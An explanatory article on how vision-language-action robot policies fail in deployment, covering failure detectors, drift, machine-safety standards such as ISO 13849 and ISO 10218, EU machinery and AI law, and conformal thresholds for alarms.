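# Safety gates, monitoring and data drift in deployed vision-language-action robots

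## How vision-language-action models control robots and how they go wrong

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into robot movements. Developers start with a vision-language model, which has already learned from images and text on the web, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. Google introduced the term with RT-2 in 2023. By October 2026, *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) had reviewed 38 VLA models that handle objects and 12 that navigate.

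Factories have begun to try VLA models on working production lines, where robots encounter things that were not in their training data. To cope with this, operators can monitor the robot for signs of failure, gate its actions (alter, block or halt some of them), and watch for drift, which is when real conditions depart from the training data.

For example, a robot arm that packs orders in a warehouse might stand between a tote of mixed goods and an open cardboard box. One camera is mounted on a frame above the station and another on the arm's wrist. The order system sends text instructions such as "put the blue mug and the phone charger in the box", and a worker collects the full boxes.

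### From image to movement

At each call, the model receives the current camera images, the instruction and the joint state (the angles of the arm's joints and the opening of its gripper). It returns an action chunk, which is a sequence a(1), a(2), …, a(H) of commands for the next H ticks of the robot's clock. Each command gives a target for the joints or for the hand, and a conventional motor controller moves the arm to that target. The arm executes the first R commands, where R is at most H. The software then calls the model again with newer images and replaces any remaining commands with the new chunk. This cycle repeats until the mug and the charger are in the box or a time limit runs out. Each attempt is called an episode. The policy is whatever chooses the actions, which here is the VLA model with its weights fixed.

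The company Physical Intelligence described a recent example, the π0.7 model, in *π0.7* (2026). The model takes up to four camera views and uses an H of 50 and an R of 15 or 25. Most of the company's robots run at 50 commands a second, so a chunk covers one second of movement and the arm carries out the first 0.3 or 0.5 seconds of it.

Chunks exist partly because large models are slow. OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, runs about six times a second on a desktop graphics card. Kadam and Parsa say chunks also reduce compounding error, in which a small mistake moves the arm to a position that no demonstration covered, which makes the next action worse.

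Executing commands in chunks creates a blind interval. The computer works out the next chunk while the arm executes the current one, and the training of π0.7 allows for a delay of up to 240 milliseconds in this step. With R at 25, the last commands executed from a chunk can therefore be based on images about three quarters of a second old. A person walking at 1.5 metres a second covers more than a metre in that time. If the worker reaches into the box just after the cameras deliver their frames, the policy cannot respond until the next chunk arrives. This is a good reason to use separate, faster devices to protect people.

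### Discrete tokens and continuous actions

VLA models generate the numbers in a chunk in different ways, and the method matters for monitoring. RT-2 and OpenVLA generate actions as tokens, the way a language model generates text. They divide each dimension of movement into bins, each with its own token, and assign a probability to every candidate token before outputting one. A later scheme, FAST, compresses the whole chunk first so that fewer tokens describe it.

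Most leading models now use flow matching, which yields continuous numbers. The model draws a chunk of pure random noise, x₀, and a part of the network called the action expert predicts a velocity v, the direction in which to push that noise given the observation o. Following the velocity from s = 0 to s = 1 gives the chunk that the robot will use:

x₁ = x₀ + ∫₀¹ v(xₛ, s, o) ds

π0.7 approximates the integral in five steps. Diffusion models likewise refine noise into actions by stages. The noise has a purpose. If half the demonstrators lifted the mug by its handle and half by its rim, the average of the two grasps would close on air, whereas a flow-matching model settles on one grasp or the other depending on the draw. (A few models, OpenVLA-OFT among them, skip the sampling and output continuous numbers directly.)

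A monitor can read a token model's token probabilities with almost no extra computation, but a high probability doesn't guarantee that the grasp will hold. A flow-matching model doesn't produce token probabilities, so *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detection across several VLA models, marks token-based scores as inapplicable to the flow-matching π0. A flow-matching model can also produce two different action chunks from the same image, both of them good, so a change in its output or internal activity may reflect only a new noise sample.

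Some monitors deal with this by drawing many chunks and measuring their spread. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, gave such methods 32 samples per step and found them too slow to run live. Their own detector always runs the network from the same noise sample, so any change in its internal activity must come from the observation. They also compare consecutive chunks, which requires no extra sampling. The last H − R commands of the old chunk cover the same moments as the start of the new one, and persistent disagreement between them is a sign of trouble.

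One network often combines the two designs. Models in the π0 family can train on discrete tokens but use a flow-matching expert to control the robot, so a monitor's designer has to know which output reaches the motors. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes this family as still a common starting point for new robot policies. A policy can also be only partly a VLA model. The system in that paper, an entry in a simulated household contest, uses an agent built on the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra for 14 of its tasks.

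### How often they succeed

On tasks close to their training data, the best models of 2026 usually succeed. *π0.7* reports success rates that often exceed 90% on tasks in the training data, and 60–80% on new tasks or tasks new to the robot. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) introduced the model of that name in November as Google DeepMind's most capable VLA model. In a trial much like the packing station, a humanoid robot running the model at two Mercedes-Benz plants picked metal brackets from bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line required. It succeeded 96% of the time, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), which adds that Google disclosed neither the number of trials nor their duration. The model did less well on other tasks, closing a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts, taking down a hanging mug in 75% and sweeping rubbish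 into a dustpan in 52%, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026).

Even if each pick succeeds 96% of the time, a robot will fill a ten-item order without a mistake only about two times in three, assuming errors are independent.

Unfamiliar conditions reduce success rates much more. On a real arm, *AC-VLA* (2026) measured 93.7% success for π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7, on four familiar tasks, and 35% on two that recombined the same objects and places. *One View, One Action* (2026) measured 72.5% for π0.5 on six familiar tasks, and 28.3% over 60 attempts on three tasks with a moved camera or a different starting pose for the arm. Both papers use π0.5 as the baseline that their own method improves on, and the trials are few, so the exact size of the drop is somewhat uncertain, though its direction is clear. In simulation, *X2Real* (2026) reports a fall from 53.9% to 34.3% under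 unfamiliar conditions for its own laboratory's model, and similar declines for the other policies tested.

Switching to another model may not help much. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested five general-purpose policies, without extra training, on tasks that require everyday physical reasoning. None scored above 30% on any task, and policies with very different designs tended to fail on the same tasks and in the same ways. The paper suggests this is because all five had learned from the same collection of robot recordings, in which case a second policy would be a poor check on the first.

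### Task failure and harm

All these percentages count task failures, where the mug is not in the box when time runs out. They don't measure harm. A gripper that repeatedly closes beside the mug until the time limit fails the task without hurting anyone, though somebody has to finish the order by hand. If the arm hits the worker's forearm while carrying the mug to the box, the usual scoring still counts the episode as a success.

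The distinction also applies to the tools. *SAFE* trains its detector on episodes labeled only by whether the robot completed its task. Those labels don't teach the detector to recognize a collision, so even a perfect score on that test wouldn't show whether it could detect the warehouse robot hitting the worker's arm. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) examines only the successful episodes of simulated robot arms, because a success rate can hide a decline in how the robot behaves during the task.

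Some task failures are easier to see than others. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) distinguishes erratic failures, in which the policy's successive plans contradict one another, from failures of task progress, in which the robot moves but the job does not advance. An arm that jerks between two mugs is failing erratically. An arm that smoothly packs the wrong charger shows nothing unusual in its motion, so a monitor can catch the mistake only if it has access to the order.

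### Monitors, gates and drift at the packing station

A monitor runs alongside the control loop and produces a score or an alarm from the images, the action chunk or the network's internal activity. It doesn't change the robot's actions. A failure detector is a monitor whose alarm is meant to signal that the current episode will fail. In *SAFE*, the alarm sounds when the score passes a threshold, and then either the system aborts the task or a person takes over. If the alarm isn't connected to a person or device that can intervene, it is only logged.

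A safety gate sits inside the control loop, either between the action chunk and the motors or on the motors' power supply. At the packing station, one gate might slow the arm whenever the worker steps close. Another, a safety filter, might replace a command that would drive the gripper into the camera frame with the nearest command that avoids the frame. The red emergency-stop button is also a gate, and machine-safety standards cover it extensively. Some gates act only when a monitor raises an alarm, while others use no information about the policy.

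Drift enters the loop from outside, over days or months, and it can start almost anywhere:

- The light changes with the season, or when someone replaces a lamp.
- A supplier puts the charger in a glossy bag instead of a carton.
- A knock turns the overhead camera a few degrees.
- Gripper pads wear smooth and joints loosen, so that the same command produces a different movement.
- The order system gets an update and sends "MUG BLU x1" where it used to send a sentence.
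- The warehouse changes the task, say by asking for fragile goods on top.
- The policy's owner installs a new version.

A detector such as the one by Seligmann and colleagues compares the network's internal activity with averages of that activity on the training data. After an update to the weights, those averages still describe the old network.

*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports that policies in earlier benchmarks were usually more sensitive to changes in camera viewpoint and the starting positions of the robot and objects than to changes in lighting and background texture. This suggests that a knocked camera is a bigger concern than a new lamp. The comparison does not cover worn parts or software updates.

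Drift also differs from a single odd input. A mug with a misprinted logo is an out-of-distribution input, meaning it is unlike anything in the training data, but the arm may well pack it without difficulty. Seligmann and colleagues point out that an unfamiliar scene need not lead to failure, and that some failures arise in scenes that look normal. A monitor that measures only how unfamiliar a scene is will therefore raise some false alarms and miss some failures.

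### Measuring a failure detector

Suppose the warehouse tries a failure detector on ten packing episodes, each limited to 30 seconds. The detector updates its score throughout each episode and raises an alarm when the score first reaches 0.60.

| Episode | Outcome | Highest score | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | failure | 0.92 | 6 s |
| 2 | failure | 0.81 | 12 s |
| 3 | failure | 0.64 | 24 s |
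| 4 | failure | 0.35 | none |
| 5 | success | 0.70 | 15 s |
| 6 | success | 0.42 | none |
| 7 | success | 0.30 | none |
| 8 | success | 0.22 | none |
| 9 | success | 0.15 | none |
| 10 | success | 0.10 | none |

The detector catches three out of four failures, or 75%. It also raises an alarm in one in six successful episodes, a false-alarm rate of about 17%. Both rates depend on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.33, the detector would catch all four failures, but the false-alarm rate would double to 33%.

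AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Four failures and six successes make 24 pairs. Episodes 1 and 2 outscore all six successes, episode 3 outscores five and episode 4 outscores four, so the failure scores higher in 21 of the 24 pairs and the AUROC is 0.875.

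The average time to detection is 14 seconds for the three failures caught, or 18 seconds if the missed failure is counted at the full 30 seconds. Leaving out misses can make a detector look fast when it catches only the obvious failures. How much a delay matters depends on the episode. For example, an alarm at 24 seconds is of little use if the mug hit the floor at 20 seconds.

None of these measures shows what share of alarms will be genuine, because that depends on how often the policy fails. Test sets tend to contain many failures. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) ran OpenVLA through 500 simulated episodes, of which 51.6% succeeded, with success rates from 12% to 80% across ten tasks. It used 324 episodes to fit its detectors, 81 to set the alarm threshold (the calibration set) and the remaining 95 for testing, of which 51 were failures. Failures are also common in the ten-episode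 example, where three of the four alarms are genuine. If the same detector monitored a packing arm that succeeds 96% of the time, then over 1,000 episodes it would catch 30 of the 40 failures but also interrupt 160 orders that would have succeeded, so only 30 of its 190 alarms would be genuine.

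## Stops, speed limits and other safety functions required by standards and law

A failure detector that misses one failure in four may still be useful when a miss only results in a badly packed order. Machine-safety standards are much stricter about anything that protects a worker's hands, and they require evidence other than a count of successful episodes. Engineers first list everything about the machine that could hurt someone. They remove the hazards they can by design, for example with a lighter arm or rounded edges, and add protective devices against the rest. Then they use circuit diagrams, component data and tests to show how rarely each device will fail. For some machines, an outside body must check the analysis and issue a certificate.

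The standards define a safety function as one whose failure would immediately increase risk, such as stopping the arm when somebody comes within two metres. Ordinary tasks like putting a blue mug in a box don't meet this definition, so the standards contain little about how a policy chooses its actions. The stop must work whatever the policy commands, whether that policy is a VLA model or a fixed program.

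### Stopping the arm

The packing station would have two kinds of stop. The worker triggers an emergency stop by pressing the red button. A protective stop usually comes from a sensor, for instance when the worker's leg crosses the beam of a laser scanner, and the job can resume afterwards. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories by what happens to the motors' power:

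- Category 0: the control system cuts the power at once. Brakes clamp the joints, and the arm comes to rest wherever its momentum carries it.
- Category 1: the motors bring the arm to rest under control, and only then does the power go off.
- Category 2: the motors bring the arm to rest and stay powered, holding it still.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. A protective stop can also be category 2, as long as a safety function monitors the stationary arm and cuts the power if it moves.

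In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) points out that stopping a robot midway through an action may create a new risk, and advises plants to define approved exit states in advance. Engineers can then test the plan by choosing random moments to withdraw the robot's permission to act and comparing its behavior with the approved exit. On restart, a VLA policy may also face a half-finished grasp that no demonstration covered.

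### How reliable a stop must be

ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems, grades safety functions by performance level. Each level corresponds to a range for the hourly probability of a dangerous failure, meaning one that leaves the function unable to act when needed.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Years of continuous running per failure |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 |
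| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 |

The required level depends on how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could avoid it. If the arm could cause a lasting injury and the worker reaches into the box all day, the stop needs level d when the worker would have a fair chance of pulling away, and level e otherwise.

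Engineers calculate the 114-year figure from failure data for relays, contacts and sensors, and from the layout of the circuit. A typical design has two channels that check each other, so that one broken relay cannot disable the stop. Software doesn't wear out, so the standard regulates how programmers specify, write and test it. The calculation also assumes that the equipment is installed correctly, so it doesn't account for a working level d scanner that fails to protect people because it faces the wrong aisle.

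### Keeping a distance

Fences are the oldest way to keep people away from robots. Where a robot and a worker have to share space, there are two main alternatives. Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops before a person can reach it. The minimum separation distance S is

S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z

Here v_h is the person's walking speed, which the standards usually set at 1.6 metres a second, and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the time the sensor and controller take to react, T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop, and B is the distance it travels while braking. C allows for an arm reaching past the point where the sensor registers a body, and Z allows for errors in the measured positions.

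In the first row of the table, the packing arm moves at 1 metre a second, the scanner and controller react in 0.1 seconds, and the arm brakes steadily to a halt in 0.4 seconds, covering 0.2 metres. C is 0.85 metres and Z is 0.15 metres. In the second row, the arm has already slowed to 0.25 metres a second and can stop in 0.1 seconds. In the third, there is no scanner, and the arm stops only if the policy detects the worker in its camera images. With π0.7's timings, that reaction can take 0.74 seconds.

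| Case | Person's walk | Robot before braking | Braking | C + Z | Distance S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed, scanner | 0.80 m | 0.10 m | 0.20 m | 1.00 m | 2.10 m |
| Slowed, scanner | 0.32 m | 0.03 m | 0.01 m | 1.00 m | 1.36 m |
| Full speed, policy only | 1.82 m | 0.74 m | 0.20 m | 1.00 m | 3.76 m |

An integrator (the firm that installs the robot) might therefore set the arm to slow down when the worker is a little over two metres away and to stop at about 1.4 metres. The third row is optimistic because it assumes that the policy always detects the worker and always stops in response.

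The distance is correct only if its inputs are, and these can change after installation. If worn brakes lengthen the stop from 0.4 to 0.5 seconds, the arm at full speed needs another 0.21 metres, so someone has to keep measuring the stopping time.

### Limiting force

The other method, power and force limiting, allows contact but keeps it mild. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification, sets limits for each part of the body based on when pain begins. For the forearm, the limit is 160 newtons when the robot traps it against something and 320 newtons for a brief impact in which the arm can recoil. For the face, the limit is 65 newtons.

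A simple spring model turns a force limit F into a speed limit:

v = F / √(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m_h + 1/m_r

The specification gives the forearm a stiffness k of 40,000 newtons per metre and an effective mass m_h of 2 kilograms. The robot's effective mass m_r is half the mass of its moving parts plus the full mass of its load. With 20 kilograms of moving parts and a 1-kilogram mug, m_r is 11 kilograms, the reduced mass μ is about 1.7 kilograms, and the robot may strike a free forearm at up to 1.2 metres per second. A hard corner, such as that of a phone charger, concentrates the force on a small patch of skin, so a separate limit on pressure will often require a lower speed.

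Either method can work without information about the policy, because a certified controller caps the arm's speed and force whatever the action chunk contains.

### ISO 10218

The main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has two parts, both revised in 2025. Part 1, for manufacturers, covers inherently safe design, risk reduction and information for use, and treats the robot as "an incomplete machine" (ISO, 2025). Part 1 does not apply where the public has access. The new edition specifies how reliable individual safety functions must be, whereas the 2011 edition mostly set one general level. It also adds cybersecurity requirements.

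Part 2 addresses the integrator, who must assess the complete installation, including the gripper, the objects it handles, the fixtures and the people nearby. It now contains the rules for shared workspaces that were previously in ISO/TS 15066. The robot's manufacturer can certify that a stop works, but only the integrator can determine whether it will stop the installed arm, with its load, before a worker reaches it.

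### Robots that fall when the power goes

Cutting the power usually makes a bolted-down arm safer, because the brakes hold it. A humanoid has to adjust its joints constantly to stay upright, so it can fall when the power is cut. Agility Robotics' newest humanoid, Digit 5, weighs 129 kilograms and stands 1.81 metres tall, according to 智东西's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026). If a uniform pole of that height toppled from upright, its top would hit the floor at about 7 metres a second. China's first national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027, recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres a second near people, according to 北京日报's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比* (2026), but a limit on walking speed doesn't reduce the danger of a fall.

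Agility Robotics' third-generation robot had only a remote emergency stop. The company later added a safety controller outside the robot, but the robot would fall whenever communication with that controller failed, according to Agility's *Built for the Real World*. Agility then put a safety PLC, a dedicated industrial computer, on board the robot and adopted category 1 stops. In these stops, the motors keep their power until the robot has come to a stop without falling over, as heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains. The PLC's safety functions meet performance level d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. Even so, Agility kept all its deployed robots behind barriers.

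Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, is meant to work without them. It monitors for people and can steer clear, stop or sit down. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes around a corner. A kneeling robot has less far to fall, and it can lose power safely if the pose is stable. But kneeling takes time, which enters the separation formula as T_s. If it took two seconds, a worker walking at 1.6 metres a second would cover 3.2 metres, so the robot would have to detect people from much farther away than the packing arm does.

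Agility's Digit 5 is supposed to share a room with people but keep its distance, which the company calls cooperative safety. In Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*, Melonie Wise, then Agility's product chief, distinguished this from collaborative safety, in which a person and a robot can handle the same object at the same time. Legged humanoids remain less predictable, and riskier near people, than similar wheeled robots, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026).

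No published ISO standard covers mobile robots that balance actively and work on industrial sites. According to MTA's *ISO/NP 25785-1*, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance, and the standard for service robots excludes industrial sites. ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. Its draft covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power", on industrial sites closed to the public. A second part will cover installation. According to ISO, the draft of the first part had reached the committee stage by June 2026, with a wider ballot still to come before publication. Until it is published, a manufacturer has to argue from general principles that a kneeling robot is safe.

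### European law from January 2027

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves. The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, lists six categories that need a third-party assessment. One covers components that use machine learning to perform safety functions and show "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Another covers machines with such systems built in.

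A VLA model that packs mugs falls outside these two categories as long as other devices protect the worker. A neural network that detects people and triggers the stop performs a safety function. Whether it is also "self-evolving" is disputed, because the regulation doesn't define the term and most such networks stop learning before they leave the factory. Cristal Standards (2025) argues that a trained model counts even if its weights never change again, because its behavior evolved during training. On the narrower reading, only a network that keeps learning on site would need the outside assessment. The broader reading fits the purpose of the rule better, because a fixed network can be just as hard to inspect, but the narrower one is closer to the ordinary meaning of the term.

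The regulation also requires that the control system of a self-evolving machine not take it beyond its defined task and movement space. The machine has to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer has to keep the data for a year in case the authorities ask for it. Anyone who changes a machine after sale, including through software, takes on the manufacturer's duties if the manufacturer did not plan the change and it creates a risk that calls for new protective measures. A new version of the packing policy that swings the arm over the worker's side of the table could be such a change.

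The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyze data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime, and to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. Companies that use the systems must monitor them, keep their logs for at least six months, and suspend use if they find a risk.

These duties were due to apply to machinery, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed that in July 2026. High-risk uses that the Act lists by purpose, such as evaluating employees, now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, a German body for workplace safety and standards. The duties will no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to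 the Machinery Regulation. These will apply from 2 August 2028, according to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* by the law firm Steptoe. It isn't yet clear how much of the duty to monitor a product after sale will carry over, because the new law mentions only health and safety requirements.

The omnibus also narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component to one intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems that serve only convenience or performance don't count. A failure detector would therefore count if it were sold to protect workers, but not if it were sold to reduce packing errors.

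Trade unions object to the change. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, imagine a forklift whose AI-based emergency brake fails to recognize a colleague stepping out from behind boxes, with no record that would let the driver or a safety representative find out why. The gap may be smaller than they suggest. The Machinery Regulation's recording duty would cover the brake if the brake counts as self-evolving, and EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* stresses that the existing safety requirements apply in full during the wait. But the regulation reserves those records for the authorities, so the driver still might never see them.

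### Whether a learned model may perform a safety function

The law permits learned safety components, subject to assessment, but many safety engineers would rather not use them. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026) calls for safety systems independent of the AI that steers the robot. On this view, the policy can take any action within limits set by scanners, relays and simple code that an inspector can read line by line.

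The best argument for this position is the amount of testing a neural network would need. Performance level d requires a rate of less than one dangerous failure per million hours. A manufacturer can't use relay failure data or the network's weights to determine how often the network will overlook a person in a grey coat against a grey wall, so it has to test. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million hours, it would need about three million hours without a dangerous miss. A fleet of 150 robots working 20 hours a day would take 1,000 days to reach that total, and in principle the test would have to start again after a software update. Agility's robots had logged just over 65,000 hours by September 2026, according to Claims Journal, and earlier models worked behind barriers.

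Drift makes the problem harder because a neural network that processes camera images can become less accurate when the warehouse's lamps or staff uniforms change, even if no component breaks. A laser scanner, by contrast, measures distance with its own light and monitors itself for faults such as a dirty window.

Supporters of learned sensing reply that the simple devices are too crude. A scanner can detect that something has crossed a plane at shin height, but it can't tell a worker from a trolley or see a person leaning over the table from the far side. A fixed zone on the floor is also of limited use for a walking robot, which carries its sensors with it. The alternative is to keep the fence, but Agility's business chief Daniel Diez told Claims Journal that no warehouse could install 150 robots if each needed its own plexiglass enclosure. Some hazards may also remain uncovered if the rules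 forbid the only sensor that can recognize them.

Nvidia's Halos for Robotics, introduced in June 2026, is the most prominent attempt to make learned sensing certifiable. *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap* (Dotson, 2026) describes an industrial computer (IGX Thor), a link that feeds it sensor data, an operating system with safety functions, and ready-made designs, including one that adds external cameras to the robot's own view. An accredited inspection lab helps companies prepare for certification by bodies such as TÜV Rheinland and UL Solutions. Agility Robotics, the first user, says Digit 5 runs its human detection on IGX Thor.

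A certified computer addresses only part of the objection. A hardware fault is unlikely to corrupt the network's output, but the network can still miss a person when the hardware works correctly. Agility acknowledges this and is contributing to ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification on AI in safety functions. It wants the specification to require measured performance, including the detection of AI failures, and monitoring for model drift after deployment.

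Instead of running robots for three million hours, testers can gather evidence faster by staging thousands of encounters or replaying recorded ones. Designers can also combine sensors. If a camera network and a radar each miss one person in 1,000, and the misses are independent, both will miss the same person once in a million encounters. The misses of two camera networks trained on similar images would probably not be independent, for the same reason that the general-purpose policies in *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* tended to fail on the same tasks.

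Much of the dispute disappears if the learned detector can only add stops to those of a conventional device, because if the detector fails, the worker is no worse off than with the conventional device alone. This isn't quite true for a humanoid, since each unnecessary drop to its knees carries some risk. The disagreement is sharpest where the learned detector is the reason for removing the fence, as it seems to be with Digit 5. Whether that is safe depends on how often the detector misses people in the light and clutter of the actual site, which can't be determined from a demonstration video.

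### Mistakes outside the certificate

Every safety function can work as certified while the arm packs the wrong charger, crushes the mug or leaves the order half done.

Some task mistakes also undermine the safety analysis. Under ISO 10218-2, the integrator assesses the objects the robot will handle, but a VLA policy can pick up any object in view that seems to match the instruction. If a box cutter has fallen into the tote and the policy grasps it, a speed that was harmless with a mug may now be dangerous. The integrator can screen the totes, restrict the instructions or keep people farther away, but each of these measures sacrifices some of the flexibility that makes a VLA model attractive. Researchers have also built gates that check the policy's actions. Some use barrier functions, a mathematical way of keeping a system within set limits, but a proof that the system stays within those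 limits does not establish a performance level for the gate.

China's new standards do address task performance. 北京日报 reports that a humanoid must grasp rigid objects with one arm at least 90% of the time, and soft or fragile ones at least 85%. E Lei, who heads standards work at the Beijing centre that led drafting of one part of the standards, calls such figures a minimum.

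## What can be proved about alarms, drift tests and motion limits

A mathematical proof can show that false alarms will be rare, or that a gripper will stay at least ten centimetres from a hand. Every such proof depends on assumptions about the robot and its surroundings, and a new lamp or a worn brake can make those assumptions false while the software keeps running as before.

### An alarm threshold from successful episodes

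The threshold of 0.60 in the ten-episode example was a guess. Conformal prediction instead sets the threshold by counting scores from successful episodes. The warehouse runs the packing policy with the detector on and its alarm disconnected, sets aside n successful episodes as a calibration set, and records the highest detector score in each. It also chooses α, the false-alarm rate it will tolerate.

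Call the peak score of the next successful episode M. The proof assumes that this episode and the n old ones are exchangeable, which means that any order of the n + 1 episodes is as likely as any other. M is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking, from lowest to highest. The chance that M is no higher than the k-th lowest calibration score is therefore at least k/(n + 1). For that chance to be at least 1 − α, k must be at least (n + 1)(1 − α), so the rule takes the next whole number:

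k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The threshold τ is the k-th lowest peak. With 60 episodes and α = 0.1, 61 × 0.9 = 54.9, which rounds up to k = 55. A new successful episode triggers the alarm only if its peak is among the six highest of the 61, which has a probability of 9.8%.

With five calibration episodes and a 10% rate, 6 × 0.9 is 5.4, which rounds up to 6. The threshold would have to be the sixth score, but there are only five, so no finite threshold has the guarantee. The guarantee requires at least 1/α − 1 calibration episodes, which is nine for a 10% rate, 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%.

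Researchers run into these limits. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) set its first threshold from 60 episodes in simulation, but it had only five recorded episodes from real arms, so it used a target false-alarm rate of 50% there. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) used 19 successful runs per task with α = 0.05, which makes the threshold the highest of the 19 peaks, so one odd run can determine it.

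The argument uses only the ranking, so it holds for any score, however poor. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) stress in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that the guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. A warehouse has only one such set, so its own false-alarm rate may differ from that average. By the paper's formula, with α = 0.1 and 60 calibration episodes, the true rate would lie between about 4.5% and 17% in nine warehouses out of ten. With 1,000 episodes, it would typically lie between 8% and 12%.

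The false-alarm rate is also an average over all kinds of episode. If one order in ten contains a glossy bag, a detector that raises an alarm on every successful order with a glossy bag, and on no other, still meets its 10% guarantee. Ranking episodes separately within each kind of order fixes this, but requires at least nine successful episodes of each kind.

### A threshold that changes during the episode

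Some scores rise as an episode goes on. For example, one version of the detector in *SAFE* adds up its outputs from step to step, so its score can only rise. To avoid false alarms, a single threshold must be higher than the scores that successful episodes reach near the end. If the robot fails in the third second, the score still has to rise a long way before it triggers an alarm.

A time-varying band solves this. The designer computes the average score μ(t) of successful episodes at each moment t and allows a margin w above it. To find w, the designer records the most that each calibration episode's score ever rises above μ(t), ranks those n amounts, and picks the k-th by the same rule as before. The alarm sounds when the score passes μ(t) + w. In *SAFE*'s version, the margin can also vary with time.

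Each episode contributes only one number to the ranking. If the designer instead set a separate 10% threshold for each of the 60 calls to the policy in a 30-second episode, and the calls were independent, 99.8% of successful episodes would trigger at least one alarm.

*Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a detector that tracks the objects in a scene, sets its margin from the plain 1 − α quantile, without the "+ 1", and describes the resulting level as approximate. With 60 episodes, using the plain quantile would mean taking the 54th value instead of the 55th, which would raise the bound on false alarms from 9.8% to 11.5%. For the bound to be strictly valid, the average μ(t) should also be computed from episodes outside the ranking.

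### Limiting missed failures

None of this limits how many failures the detector misses, because the calibration set contains no failures. A detector that outputs random numbers would pass the same test, raising an alarm on about 10% of successes and 10% of failures. *SAFE* says that it can declare a failure "with nominal confidence 1 − α" when a score falls outside the band, which readers could take to mean that 90% of alarms are genuine. On a packing arm that succeeds 96% of the time, the random detector would raise about 96 false alarms and four genuine ones in 1,000 orders.

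The same ranking argument can bound the rate of missed failures. The designer ranks the peak scores of m failed episodes and sets the threshold at the j-th lowest. A new failure that is exchangeable with the old ones then scores below the threshold with probability at most j/(m + 1). With 30 recorded failures, setting the threshold at the lowest peak gives a miss rate of at most 1/31, or 3.2%. Luo, Zhao and colleagues developed this approach for robots in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021). Their algorithm has a slightly looser bound of ε + 1/(m + 1), where ε is set by the user, and they recommend about 30 unsafe examples for a target of 5%. A quadcopter study, *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), had 25 unsafe flights, so the lowest miss rate it could enforce was 1/26.

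A perfect record on 30 failures proves little about a fixed detector, because one that misses 5% of failures would still catch all 30 about 21% of the time. The conformal guarantee can hold with so few examples because it is weaker, applying only on average over calibration sets as well as over new failures. Collecting even 30 failures would take the packing arm about 750 orders.

Lowering the miss rate can increase false alarms. Luo and colleagues tested their method on simulated grasps, using a neural network's predicted chance of a successful pick as the score. With the permitted miss rate set to 5%, the system missed 5% of failed picks and raised false alarms on 11% of good ones. At 10%, it missed 10% and raised false alarms on 4%. When they replaced the network's output with random noise, the miss rate stayed within the limit, but the system raised false alarms on 90–95% of good picks.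 They also proved that no method based on ranking can have a false-alarm rate below 1 − (m + 1)ε, where m is the number of recorded failures and ε is the permitted miss rate. With nine recorded failures and a 5% limit, any such method would raise false alarms on at least half of all successes.

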